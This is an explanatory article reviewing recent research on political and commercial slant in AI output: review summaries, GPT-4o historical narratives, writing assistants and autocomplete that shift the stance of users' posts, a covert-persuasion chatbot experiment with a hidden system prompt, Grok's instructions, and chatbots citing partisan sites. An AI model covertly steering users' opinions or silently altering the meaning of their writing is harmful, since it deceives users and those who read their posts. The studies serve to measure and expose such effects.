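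UC San Diego says the researchers deliberately chose extreme cases. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a summary turns a bad review into a good one, which is closer to an error than to a subtle bias. It did not measure how much AI summaries raise sales on average. In the first version of the paper, each of the four models turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary in only about 4 percent of cases. A 31-point gap in 4 percent of cases averages out to a little over one point across all summaries.

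Summaries may even reduce sales, since the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral. This happened in 6 to 7 percent of cases for three of the models and 21 percent for Phi-3. The university's announcement attributes the effect on shoppers to a "positive framing" that models introduce, but the models tested first more often toned praise down.

### Where the summary appears

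A second shopping experiment gives a better idea of how people combine an AI summary with the reviews beneath it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants first saw the product description from Amazon, then either an AI summary or some customer reviews, and finally the other. After each step, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it.

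The researchers started from real Amazon summaries and changed some of the wording to reverse the verdict. For example, a camera with fast autofocus became one with slow autofocus, while the sentence structure stayed the same. The positive and negative summaries were therefore alike in length and style, which avoids one weakness of the San Diego experiment.

Positive summaries raised people's opinions and negative ones lowered them, with negative summaries having the stronger effect. The order mattered most. An AI summary had more influence when people saw it before the reviews, while reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two disagreed, people sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

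People did not trust AI summaries more than they trusted other customers. They said the reviews were more helpful, but their ratings showed that the summaries sometimes influenced them more. A shop that puts the summary above the reviews gives it the most influence, and many shoppers may not notice the effect.

### Eighteen attempts at a fix

Alessa and colleagues also tested 18 ways of reducing the problems in summaries and fact-checking. Some change only the prompt, for example by telling the model not to alter the text's sentiment or leave out any part of it. Others change how the model picks its words or how it receives the source. The table gives results for one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on product reviews, taken from the first version of the paper. Coverage is the summary's average similarity to the three parts of the source, so higher is better. For the other two columns,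 lower is better.

| Method | Coverage | Favours the beginning | Changes the sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Summarise each third separately, then combine | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Keep the text's unpredictability steady | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Shuffle the sentences of the source | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Make negative words less likely | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
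| Warn the model about bias | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |

All five methods improved coverage but also made the model favour the beginning more often. The best result on sentiment, a reduction of less than one percentage point, came from making negative words less likely. This is itself a slant, because it could soften a customer's justified complaints. The warning prompt made the sentiment of reviews slightly less faithful, but it reduced changes on news interviews from 21.9 to 21.0 percent. UC San Diego describes the results as mixed, because some methods helped particular models in particular situations but none worked for every model and situation.

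### Two historical events, told by GPT-4o and Wikipedia

Sentiment is a crude measure of slant. An account of a strike can be neutral in tone and still focus on the workers' grievances or on the disruption the strike caused. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) measured how this kind of framing affects readers' political opinions. They distinguish slant that a user requests from latent bias, which is slant in a model's default output.

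The experiment had 1,912 participants, chosen to resemble the US population. Each read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries that GPT-4o had written as a "historian and teacher", or with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the GPT-4o summaries were factually accurate.

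After each summary, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them.

| Summaries | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
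| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

People who read the default summaries gave slightly more liberal answers than people who read Wikipedia. The effect was small, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.14, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If you picked one reader from each group at random, the reader of the default summaries would be more liberal about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the summaries made no difference.

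Shu and colleagues describe the change as a move from a moderate stance towards a "somewhat liberal" one, which makes it sound bigger than it was. The two averages differ by a tenth of a point, and both are about halfway between "moderate" (3) and "somewhat liberal" (4).

The result also weakens when the researchers split readers by ideology. The default summaries had no statistically significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives. The groups may have been too small to detect a small effect. But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can measure evidence for the absence of an effect, and found moderate evidence in all three groups that the summaries had none. That is hard to reconcile with a real effect on readers as a whole, and the overall finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

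The evidence for an effect of deliberate liberal framing is stronger. This framing moved all three groups by 0.18 to 0.21 points. Conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have written less convincing conservative summaries because the instruction conflicted with its own slant.

### Is Wikipedia neutral?

The experiment shows that GPT-4o's summaries differ from Wikipedia's, but not which of them is slanted. Wikipedia's volunteer writers also have to decide what to stress in an account of a strike. If their articles on these two events lean slightly conservative, GPT-4o's summaries could be the more balanced ones. Companies have started to offer rival encyclopedias written by AI, such as xAI's Grokipedia, partly because people disagree about whether Wikipedia is slanted.

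Another possible baseline is the midpoint between the average opinions of people who read the two deliberately slanted versions, about 3.52. Wikipedia readers were 0.05 points below it and readers of the default summaries 0.05 above it, so by this measure the two sources were equally far from the centre. This midpoint isn't neutral either, because GPT-4o wrote both slanted versions and may have been better at one of them. Still, the comparison shows how much the finding of a liberal slant depends on using Wikipedia as the baseline. Entman's polling example had the same problem.

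Some other evidence does point to a slant in the model. In supplementary tests, GPT-4o tended to write liberal-framed summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, even without the instruction to act as a historian. These results make it less likely that the slant comes from two unusual events or an odd prompt, but they cover only one model, which OpenAI released in 2024.

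### Eight weeks of covert argument

Shu and colleagues measured opinions once, right after people read the summaries. They point to the "increasingly routine and widespread reliance" on AI tools for information, but they don't claim that small shifts add up over time. That is still a worry, because if two short texts can shift opinion by a tenth of a point, a year of daily answers might shift it much more.

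The best available test is an experiment from autumn 2026, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first kept using the normal chatbot. For the second, the researchers used a hidden system prompt to instruct the chatbot to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The chatbot could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fitted naturally, as in a conversation about jobs or taxes. The third group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about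 basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert argument and by 21 after the open conversation. The 1-point shift is within the range of chance, and the 0.034 shift on the full scale is only just outside it.

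Velez and colleagues found no sign that the effect grew. They asked about basic income in seven weekly surveys, and the covert group did not differ significantly from the others in any of them. They also used earlier conversations to estimate how often each person would give the chatbot an opening to persuade them. The third of users predicted to give the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third predicted to give the fewest, but their opinions did not shift any further.

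Timing may be part of the reason. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. This suggests that much of the influence wears off within days, which would stop small effects from building up. But this evidence is weak, because people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either form of persuasion lasts.

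These results count against the idea that small effects automatically add up, but they do not rule it out, because participants saw so little slanted text. Over eight weeks, 40 percent of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. People steered towards the policy had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those steered against it had 1.8. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see at least one mention. After five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested topics on the home page. Someone who asks a chatbot about the news every day might see far more slanted text than these participants did.

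### How covert argument differs from latent bias

To argue covertly, a chatbot has to bring up a subject that the user did not ask about, and Velez and colleagues found that it did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. In the covert conversations, the sentences that named basic income came to a median of only 54 words. Latent bias, by contrast, affects the answer to the question that the user did ask. Someone who asks about the Seattle strike will read the model's framing of it throughout the answer.

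Even so, most people seldom ask chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. People would encounter latent bias on those subjects more often than a hidden campaign about basic income, but still in a small share of their conversations.

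The covert chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, so it moved some people towards basic income and others away from it. A latent liberal or conservative slant, by contrast, would push every reader the same way, so even a small push could change the overall balance of opinion. Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election, although they expect weaker effects on issues where people have firmer views.

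Users are probably less likely to notice latent bias. People in the covert group were somewhat more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried this would risk losing customers, and outside auditors could notice that the chatbot had started to answer the same questions differently. Latent bias may produce no sudden change to detect, and an auditor would have to decide what a neutral answer looks like.

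A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to testing latent bias. During the first four weeks, they paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave half of them a balanced account of social media's advantages and disadvantages and the other half a more positive view. All the users knew the topic of the conversation, and only the slant of the answers differed.

The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, close to the 0.14 that Shu and colleagues found for GPT-4o's default summaries. Three weeks later, the shift was still 0.101 standard deviations. The slant was deliberate, and users were paid to discuss the subject, so an unplanned slant in everyday use might have less effect. Still, the result suggests that a one-sided answer can influence people for weeks, even though a passing remark in an unrelated conversation hardly moves them. All these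 experiments measured people individually, and none tracked what happens when readers repeat a slanted account to others on a social network.

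## Writing assistants that shift the stance of users' posts

When AI rewrites a social media post, the writer's friends and followers will take any slant it adds for the writer's own opinion. Platforms have made AI rewriting easy. LinkedIn, for example, offered an AI tool for improving posts for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

An edit can even reverse a post's stance. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave one model a post that mocked the United Nations for worrying about cracking ice and ended with the hashtag #climatechangehoax. The model's "improved" version warned that Arctic ice was thinning and ended with #ClimateAction.

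### Scoring the stance of a post

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Eight were open models that anyone can download, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The main task used Twitter posts from 2016 about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The researchers asked each model to improve a post, make it more engaging or polish it, and instructed it in the system prompt to keep "the user's voice and meaning". In a second task, the models wrote posts from one-sentence arguments on topics such as gun control and the death penalty.

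The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) using embedding models, which give similar texts similar lists of numbers. For each topic, they averaged the lists for human texts in favour and, separately, for human texts against. A new text scored higher the closer its list was to the first average and the further from the second. The final score combined the scores from five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

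Directional bias is the edited text's score minus the original's (β = y − x). In one post, a feminist joked that wanting a better world "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 changed this to "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, a bias of 0.261. The researchers averaged this difference over equal numbers of posts for and against each topic. If a model only made every post more forceful, the changes on the two sides would roughly cancel out. An average clearly above or below zero therefore means the model shifts posts towards one side.

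The score measures how confidently the classifiers can tell which side a text is on, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a stronger opinion. A vague post that becomes clearer can score higher even if the view behind it is the same. Posts that switch sides are easier to interpret. The researchers counted these separately and left them out of the main analysis, since few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view. The table shows how often posts switched sides with one version of Gemma 3 and with GPT-5.6 Luna.

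| Topic | Gemma 3, against to in favour | Gemma 3, in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna, in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
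| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.6 Luna switched far fewer posts than Gemma, though it still turned about a fifth of the texts against gun control into texts supporting it. Some of these switches may be scoring errors. The classifiers correctly labelled 87 percent of the human-written Twitter posts but only 82 percent of those on feminism, and they may do worse on polished AI prose. A classifier that labels a friendly tone as support could produce such lopsided results, though random errors would not. Human ratings would settle whether the switches are real, and Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend them as a next step.

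### Which way the posts moved

The models mostly shifted posts in the same direction. They tended to move them in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty, according to the researchers' own summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026).

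Most of this list looks liberal, but a simple left-wing slant does not explain all the results. On average, Gemma moved posts about Clinton in her favour and posts about Trump in his. The results on atheism are even harder to explain. The models were positive about atheism when the researchers asked them directly for a statement, yet their edits tended to push posts against it. For example, Gemma rewrote a post saying that Jesus "wasn't real" to say that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today", and the score fell from 0.757 to 0.108.

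One possible explanation is that the model tries to make posts more polite. Online attacks on feminists, a politician or religion are often sarcastic, and the model may remove the attack along with the sarcasm. That would shift posts in favour of feminism, both politicians and religion, and therefore against atheism. The dataset also treats ordinary religious posts, such as a list of the Ten Commandments, as "against" atheism, so a warmer tone about faith lowers the score.

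A model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it edits. The two were only moderately correlated (0.41) across all the topics and models compared. On atheism, anyone who relied on a chatbot's stated views would have wrongly predicted the direction in which its edits shifted posts.

### Writers seldom correct the AI's version

A slanted edit would matter less if writers fixed it before posting. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 1,501 British adults. For each of three political proposals, participants rated how much they agreed, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote its own paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

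The writers edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, usually very slightly, and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63 percent of the time. Separate readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on scales from 0 to 100. With AI, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their politics, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic. They also seemed better educated and richer. These changes persisted when the AI rewrote a full paragraph, but they were smaller than when it had only a rating or a list of reasons to work from.

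Röttger and colleagues found that AI makes people seem more extreme whichever side they are on. This differs from the skew Tsirtsis and colleagues measured, which was a push towards one particular side, but a writing assistant could produce both.

The baseline is the writer's own paragraph, which may not fully reflect what the writer thinks. Someone with firm views can write a hesitant paragraph, and in about half the cases where participants preferred the AI's version, they said it expressed their opinion better. Even so, most participants said they did not want AI to make their politics seem more extreme.

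*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Leibo, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) found that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on the question, which looks like the opposite of Röttger's result. The results may differ because Röttger's participants had stated their opinions before the AI wrote anything, whereas someone who uses a model throughout may end up with its noncommittal default answer. The paper also found that models changed the meaning of essays when told to correct only the grammar.

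Telling a model to preserve the writer's stance may not help much either. When Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction to do so, the shift towards extremity fell from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A more elaborate method did reduce the shift, to 3.4 points. The AI wrote several drafts, and a program trained on readers' ratings picked the one closest to how the writer's own text would come across. But writers also preferred the AI's text less often, in 48.8 percent of cases instead of 58.9. The less extreme drafts also seemed less clear and confident, and writers like to seem both, so a company that fixed the problem this way might lose users.

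In another experiment with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The gap was 2.9 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions most, and close to zero where it had changed them little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion causes the effect. But AI tended to change weak paragraphs the most, so part of the 2.9-point gap may be due to how unconvincing the originals were.

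### Writing with a slanted autocomplete

Autocomplete can affect writers earlier in the process, because it suggests words while they are still deciding what to say. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test of this effect. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others used a GPT-3 assistant with a hidden prompt telling it to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad.

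People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the negative assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The effect was larger among the fastest writers, some of whom may have accepted suggestions just to finish quickly, but it was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on a post of about five sentences.

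The assistant also seemed to change what people thought. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. Few noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of people who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 percent of those who disagreed with it, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

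Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, so they could not measure how much any individual's opinion had changed. Members of the same team have since run two more experiments with over 2,500 people, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, users of a slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, including those who had accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of users called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

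In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how such suggestions influence writers by interviewing 19 people as they watched recordings of their own writing sessions. A suggestion appeared when the writers paused to think, and many stopped developing their own idea to decide whether they agreed with the AI's. They then added examples from their own lives to the suggestions they accepted, which made the ideas feel like their own. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". The bias was subtle because each suggestion was reasonable, but they all supported the same side.

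Participants felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the AI offered. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the sessions from 2023. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high, and the odds that the writer discussed it in their own words were 65 percent higher. Part of this link may arise because the assistant continued whatever the person had already written and so sometimes picked up the writer's own topic. That cannot explain why people randomly given a positive or a negative assistant covered noticeably different topics.

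All these assistants were designed to be one-sided. In the 2023 study, 86 percent of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the intended view. An ordinary assistant with a mild slant would probably have a smaller effect, but none of these experiments tested one.

### Warnings

Warning users about the bias has had mixed results. Röttger and colleagues showed some writers messages such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". These writers did not edit the AI's text reliably more often, and they liked it just as much. Science News reports that a disclaimer like the one in ChatGPT did not protect users of the slanted autocomplete either.

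Warnings can work in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less able to change people's minds about economic policy when they had first read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes a classification task in which the AI made systematic mistakes. In one experiment, a general warning made people less likely to repeat those mistakes later on their own, but did not stop them from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping.

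People who are warned that a chatbot favours the other party have a reason to resist it, but writers have less reason to resist an assistant that makes their prose sound better. Autocomplete also offers its suggestions just as they are looking for words.

### How small shifts could grow on a social network

If many people accept slanted edits, they will also read each other's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a mathematical model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to estimate what would happen. Each person has an opinion *x* between 0 and 1, and the AI changes the opinion in each post as follows:

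$$f(x) = mx + (1-m)\nu$$

Here *ν* is the opinion the AI pulls posts towards, and *m* is the weight the original opinion keeps. If *m* is 0.9 and *ν* is 0.7, a post's original opinion of 0.45 becomes 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.475, a shift of 0.025.

People then read the edited posts and update their opinions:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda x_i(0) + (1-\lambda)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j(t))$$

The number *λ* is the weight people give their original view, and *W<sub>ij</sub>* is how much person *j* influences person *i*. If *λ* is 0.2, people base a fifth of their new opinion on their original view and the rest on the posts they read.

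Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.45, slightly against some proposal. In the first round, people read posts that average 0.475, and the average opinion becomes 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.475 = 0.47. Their next posts start from 0.47, and the AI raises them to 0.493. After reading those, people average about 0.484. Each round adds less than the one before, because everyone's original view keeps pulling them back. The total shift in the long run is:

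$$\text{long-run shift} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times \text{one-off shift}$$

In this example, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.86, so the one-off shift of 0.025 grows to about 0.071. This moves the population's average opinion from slightly against the proposal to slightly in favour, at 0.521.

This formula assumes that the AI edits everyone's posts, that everyone is equally stubborn, and that influence is evenly balanced, as it is when friends influence each other equally. Even under these assumptions, shifts do not always grow. If people give half the weight to their original view, the fraction is 0.91 and the long-run shift is slightly smaller than the one-off shift. The largest multiples come from the weakest edits, so a high multiple can still mean a small change in opinion.

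Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with edits based on Gemma's actual behaviour. They compared a network where 60 percent of users let the model edit their posts with one where nobody used AI. In the most extreme case, the long-run shift in opinion was 8.9 times the one-off shift. Opinion moved most when people were easily influenced and almost evenly split, and the AI favoured the smaller side.

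These figures come from a model, not from observed changes in public opinion. The links between users were real, but the researchers generated the users' opinions and stubbornness at random. They also assumed that users who adopted the AI accepted every edit and that no news or outside events affected anyone. Röttger's results make the assumption about edits more plausible, since writers left most AI text unchanged, but real users also write many posts without AI. The experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which eight weeks of covert argument barely moved opinion, does not test the model directly, because its participants did not pass the slant on to each other. To test the model, researchers would have to follow real users on a platform.

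### One line in Grok's instructions

A company can change an assistant's slant without retraining the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues added sentences to Gemma's system prompt that ranged from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views". The edits shifted towards the views in the prompt, and as the prompts became more conservative, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. This also suggests that the stance scores reflect real differences in the text.

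The researchers also found a slant in a prompt that a company actually used, even though it mentioned neither politics nor abortion. The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which its chatbot Grok gives background on a post in three short points. X has published the instructions Grok receives, so the researchers could recreate the feature. They ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. GPT-5.4 then labelled the resulting 1,170 claims as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

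For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's position and 4 percent opposed it. The researchers call the gap in supporting claims the support bias and estimated it at 0.24, which means that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one.

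X's instructions included four guidelines for a good answer. The researchers removed each in turn and reran the test. One guideline told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for unafraid of unpopular opinions). Without this guideline, the support bias was no longer statistically significant. Including it raised the bias by an estimated 0.20, which accounts for most of the total. None of the other three guidelines had this effect.

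The study is smaller than the number of claims suggests, because all 1,170 came from the same 78 posts, which were ten years old and covered a single issue. The researchers' statistical model accounted for the repeated use of the same posts, and the resulting range for the support bias is wide, from 0.09 to 0.38. The pro-life posts may also have been easier to support than the pro-choice ones, for example because they made more factual claims.

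Another doubt concerns GPT-5.4, the model used to judge which side each factual statement helps. It may identify pro-life claims more readily than pro-choice ones, which could have inflated the 0.24. The researchers gave it five examples of each label, but one of the anti-abortion examples appears twice, leaving only four different ones.

The finding about the guideline is stronger because only the instructions changed, not the posts or the judge. Any consistent error by the judge, or any difference between the two sets of posts, would affect the results with and without the guideline about equally. The researchers do not show that X intended the slant. A general instruction to challenge mainstream views could favour different sides on different issues, and they tested it only on abortion. They also argue that EU law probably does not cover this kind of slant.

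## The sources behind election answers and Grokipedia

A chatbot given the same instructions can also answer differently if its sources change. This matters especially for elections, because a model's training usually ends before the campaign does, so the chatbot has to look up recent events on the web.

### How a web search becomes an answer

The model turns the user's question into one or more short search queries. A search engine compares these with its index of web pages and ranks the matches, typically by how closely a page fits the query, how recent it is and how many other sites link to it. The chatbot's software then gives the model the text of a few high-ranking pages, or passages from them. The model condenses this text into an answer and adds links.

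Suppose a voter asks what a senator has done about drug prices. The model could search for the senator's bills on drug prices or for the senator's donations from drug companies, and the two searches would find different pages. Suppose it searches for the bills, and the top five pages all come from outlets that support the senator and describe three bills the senator sponsored to lower prices. A local newspaper reported that the senator also voted against a price cap, but that report ranks twelfth and the model never receives it. The model summarises the three bills correctly and links to a page for each.

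A user who checked every link would not find the missing vote, because it appears only on a lower-ranked page that the chatbot doesn't show.

Condensing sources can also remove clues about who is behind them. A visitor to a site may notice a donation button or an "About" page that names a political group, but a chatbot's answer shows only the site's name and a link.

### Partisan sites that resemble local newspapers

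Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked seven chatbots about the elections and counted how often their answers cited partisan sites that look like local newspapers. It published the results in Politico on September 25, and Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises them.

The names of two sites that covered Alaska's Senate race don't reveal who is behind them. American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, is behind The Alaska Navigator. Readers know this only because a local outlet, the Juneau Independent, looked into it. That outlet also had to explain that it was unrelated to The Alaska Independent.

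The table shows how many answers cited at least one partisan site. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
| All seven | 81 of 168 | 48.2% |

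Only one answer labeled a site it cited as partisan. In 13 answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site, though other links sometimes followed.

With 24 answers per chatbot, small gaps mean little, such as the two-answer gap between Claude and Gemini. The overall rate of 48.2 percent also depends on how NewsGuard chose its questions. According to Novaknown, the prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, or two prompts per site if the analysts divided them evenly. A question about a topic that one of these sites has covered is much more likely to bring up that site than a random question. So the audit does not show that voters see such sites in half of all election answers. The missing labels are stronger evidence, because the choice of questions does not explain why a chatbot cites a partisan site without identifying it as partisan.

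Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers (36.3 percent) and right-leaning sites in 20 (11.9 percent). These add up to exactly 81, so apparently no answer cited both kinds. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period. If they published about three times as much, a politically neutral search engine could produce roughly this ratio. The answers would still draw more on one side, and whoever can afford to publish the most would benefit.

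NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and an audit showing that chatbots don't identify partisan sources is good publicity for the extension. The audit is also hard to check. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, which covers its audits of false claims, NewsGuard warns that repeating a test weeks later will probably give different results, because the available reporting changes and answers can vary with a user's location, language and subscription.

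### What other tests of sources found

Journalists who ran their own tests found similar problems. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), a report for the broadcaster NPR, describes sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races. ChatGPT used these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Since both search the same public web, this suggests that a company can keep at least some such sites out of its answers.

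One person can also have a large effect on which sources chatbots cite. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes Washington Post tests of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit voter guides, but in the Post's second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well. These counts do not measure whether the answers took on the site's slant.

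Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a broader test in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on many news topics. On elections, 90 percent of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36 percent contained a factual error, so more than half of the election answers apparently failed without getting a fact wrong. Such a high failure rate suggests a strict standard, which many newspaper articles might not meet either.

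NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that, in tests by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots passed on false claims less often than the first page of search results did. For the most part, the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines did. But a chatbot combines its sources into one account instead of leaving the reader to choose among several named sites, as a page of search results does.

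### News sources in Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Chatbots and other AI systems also draw on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, launched it in October 2025 to correct what Musk sees as left-wing bias in Wikipedia. By March 2026, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, according to a count quoted in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026).

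In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, published in PNAS, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared the two encyclopedias. They started with the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia pages and found 17,790 usable matches on Grokipedia in November 2025. Heavily edited pages tend to concern famous or disputed subjects, so the sample does not represent either encyclopedia as a whole.

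The researchers combined eight measures of similarity in wording, meaning and style, and the article pairs fell into two groups. In 34 percent of pairs, Grokipedia's article closely resembled Wikipedia's. The other 66 percent differed much more, and in these Grokipedia's articles averaged 8,983 words against Wikipedia's 6,915. Grokipedia also gave fewer references, even in the articles that closely resembled Wikipedia's, which had 21 per 1,000 words compared with Wikipedia's 34.

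To measure political leaning, the researchers gave each news outlet an article cited a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right), using an existing database. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, an earlier version of the study, explain the calculation. An article's score *B* is the average of its outlets' scores *b*, weighted by the number of times *n* that it cites each outlet *d*:

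$$B = \frac{\sum_d n_d b_d}{\sum_d n_d} \qquad \text{shift} = B_{\text{Grokipedia}} - B_{\text{Wikipedia}}$$

Suppose Wikipedia's article cites an outlet with a score of −0.4 three times and one with a score of 0.2 once, for an average of −0.25. If Grokipedia's article cites each outlet twice, its average is −0.1. This is a shift of 0.15 to the right, although both articles still lean left.

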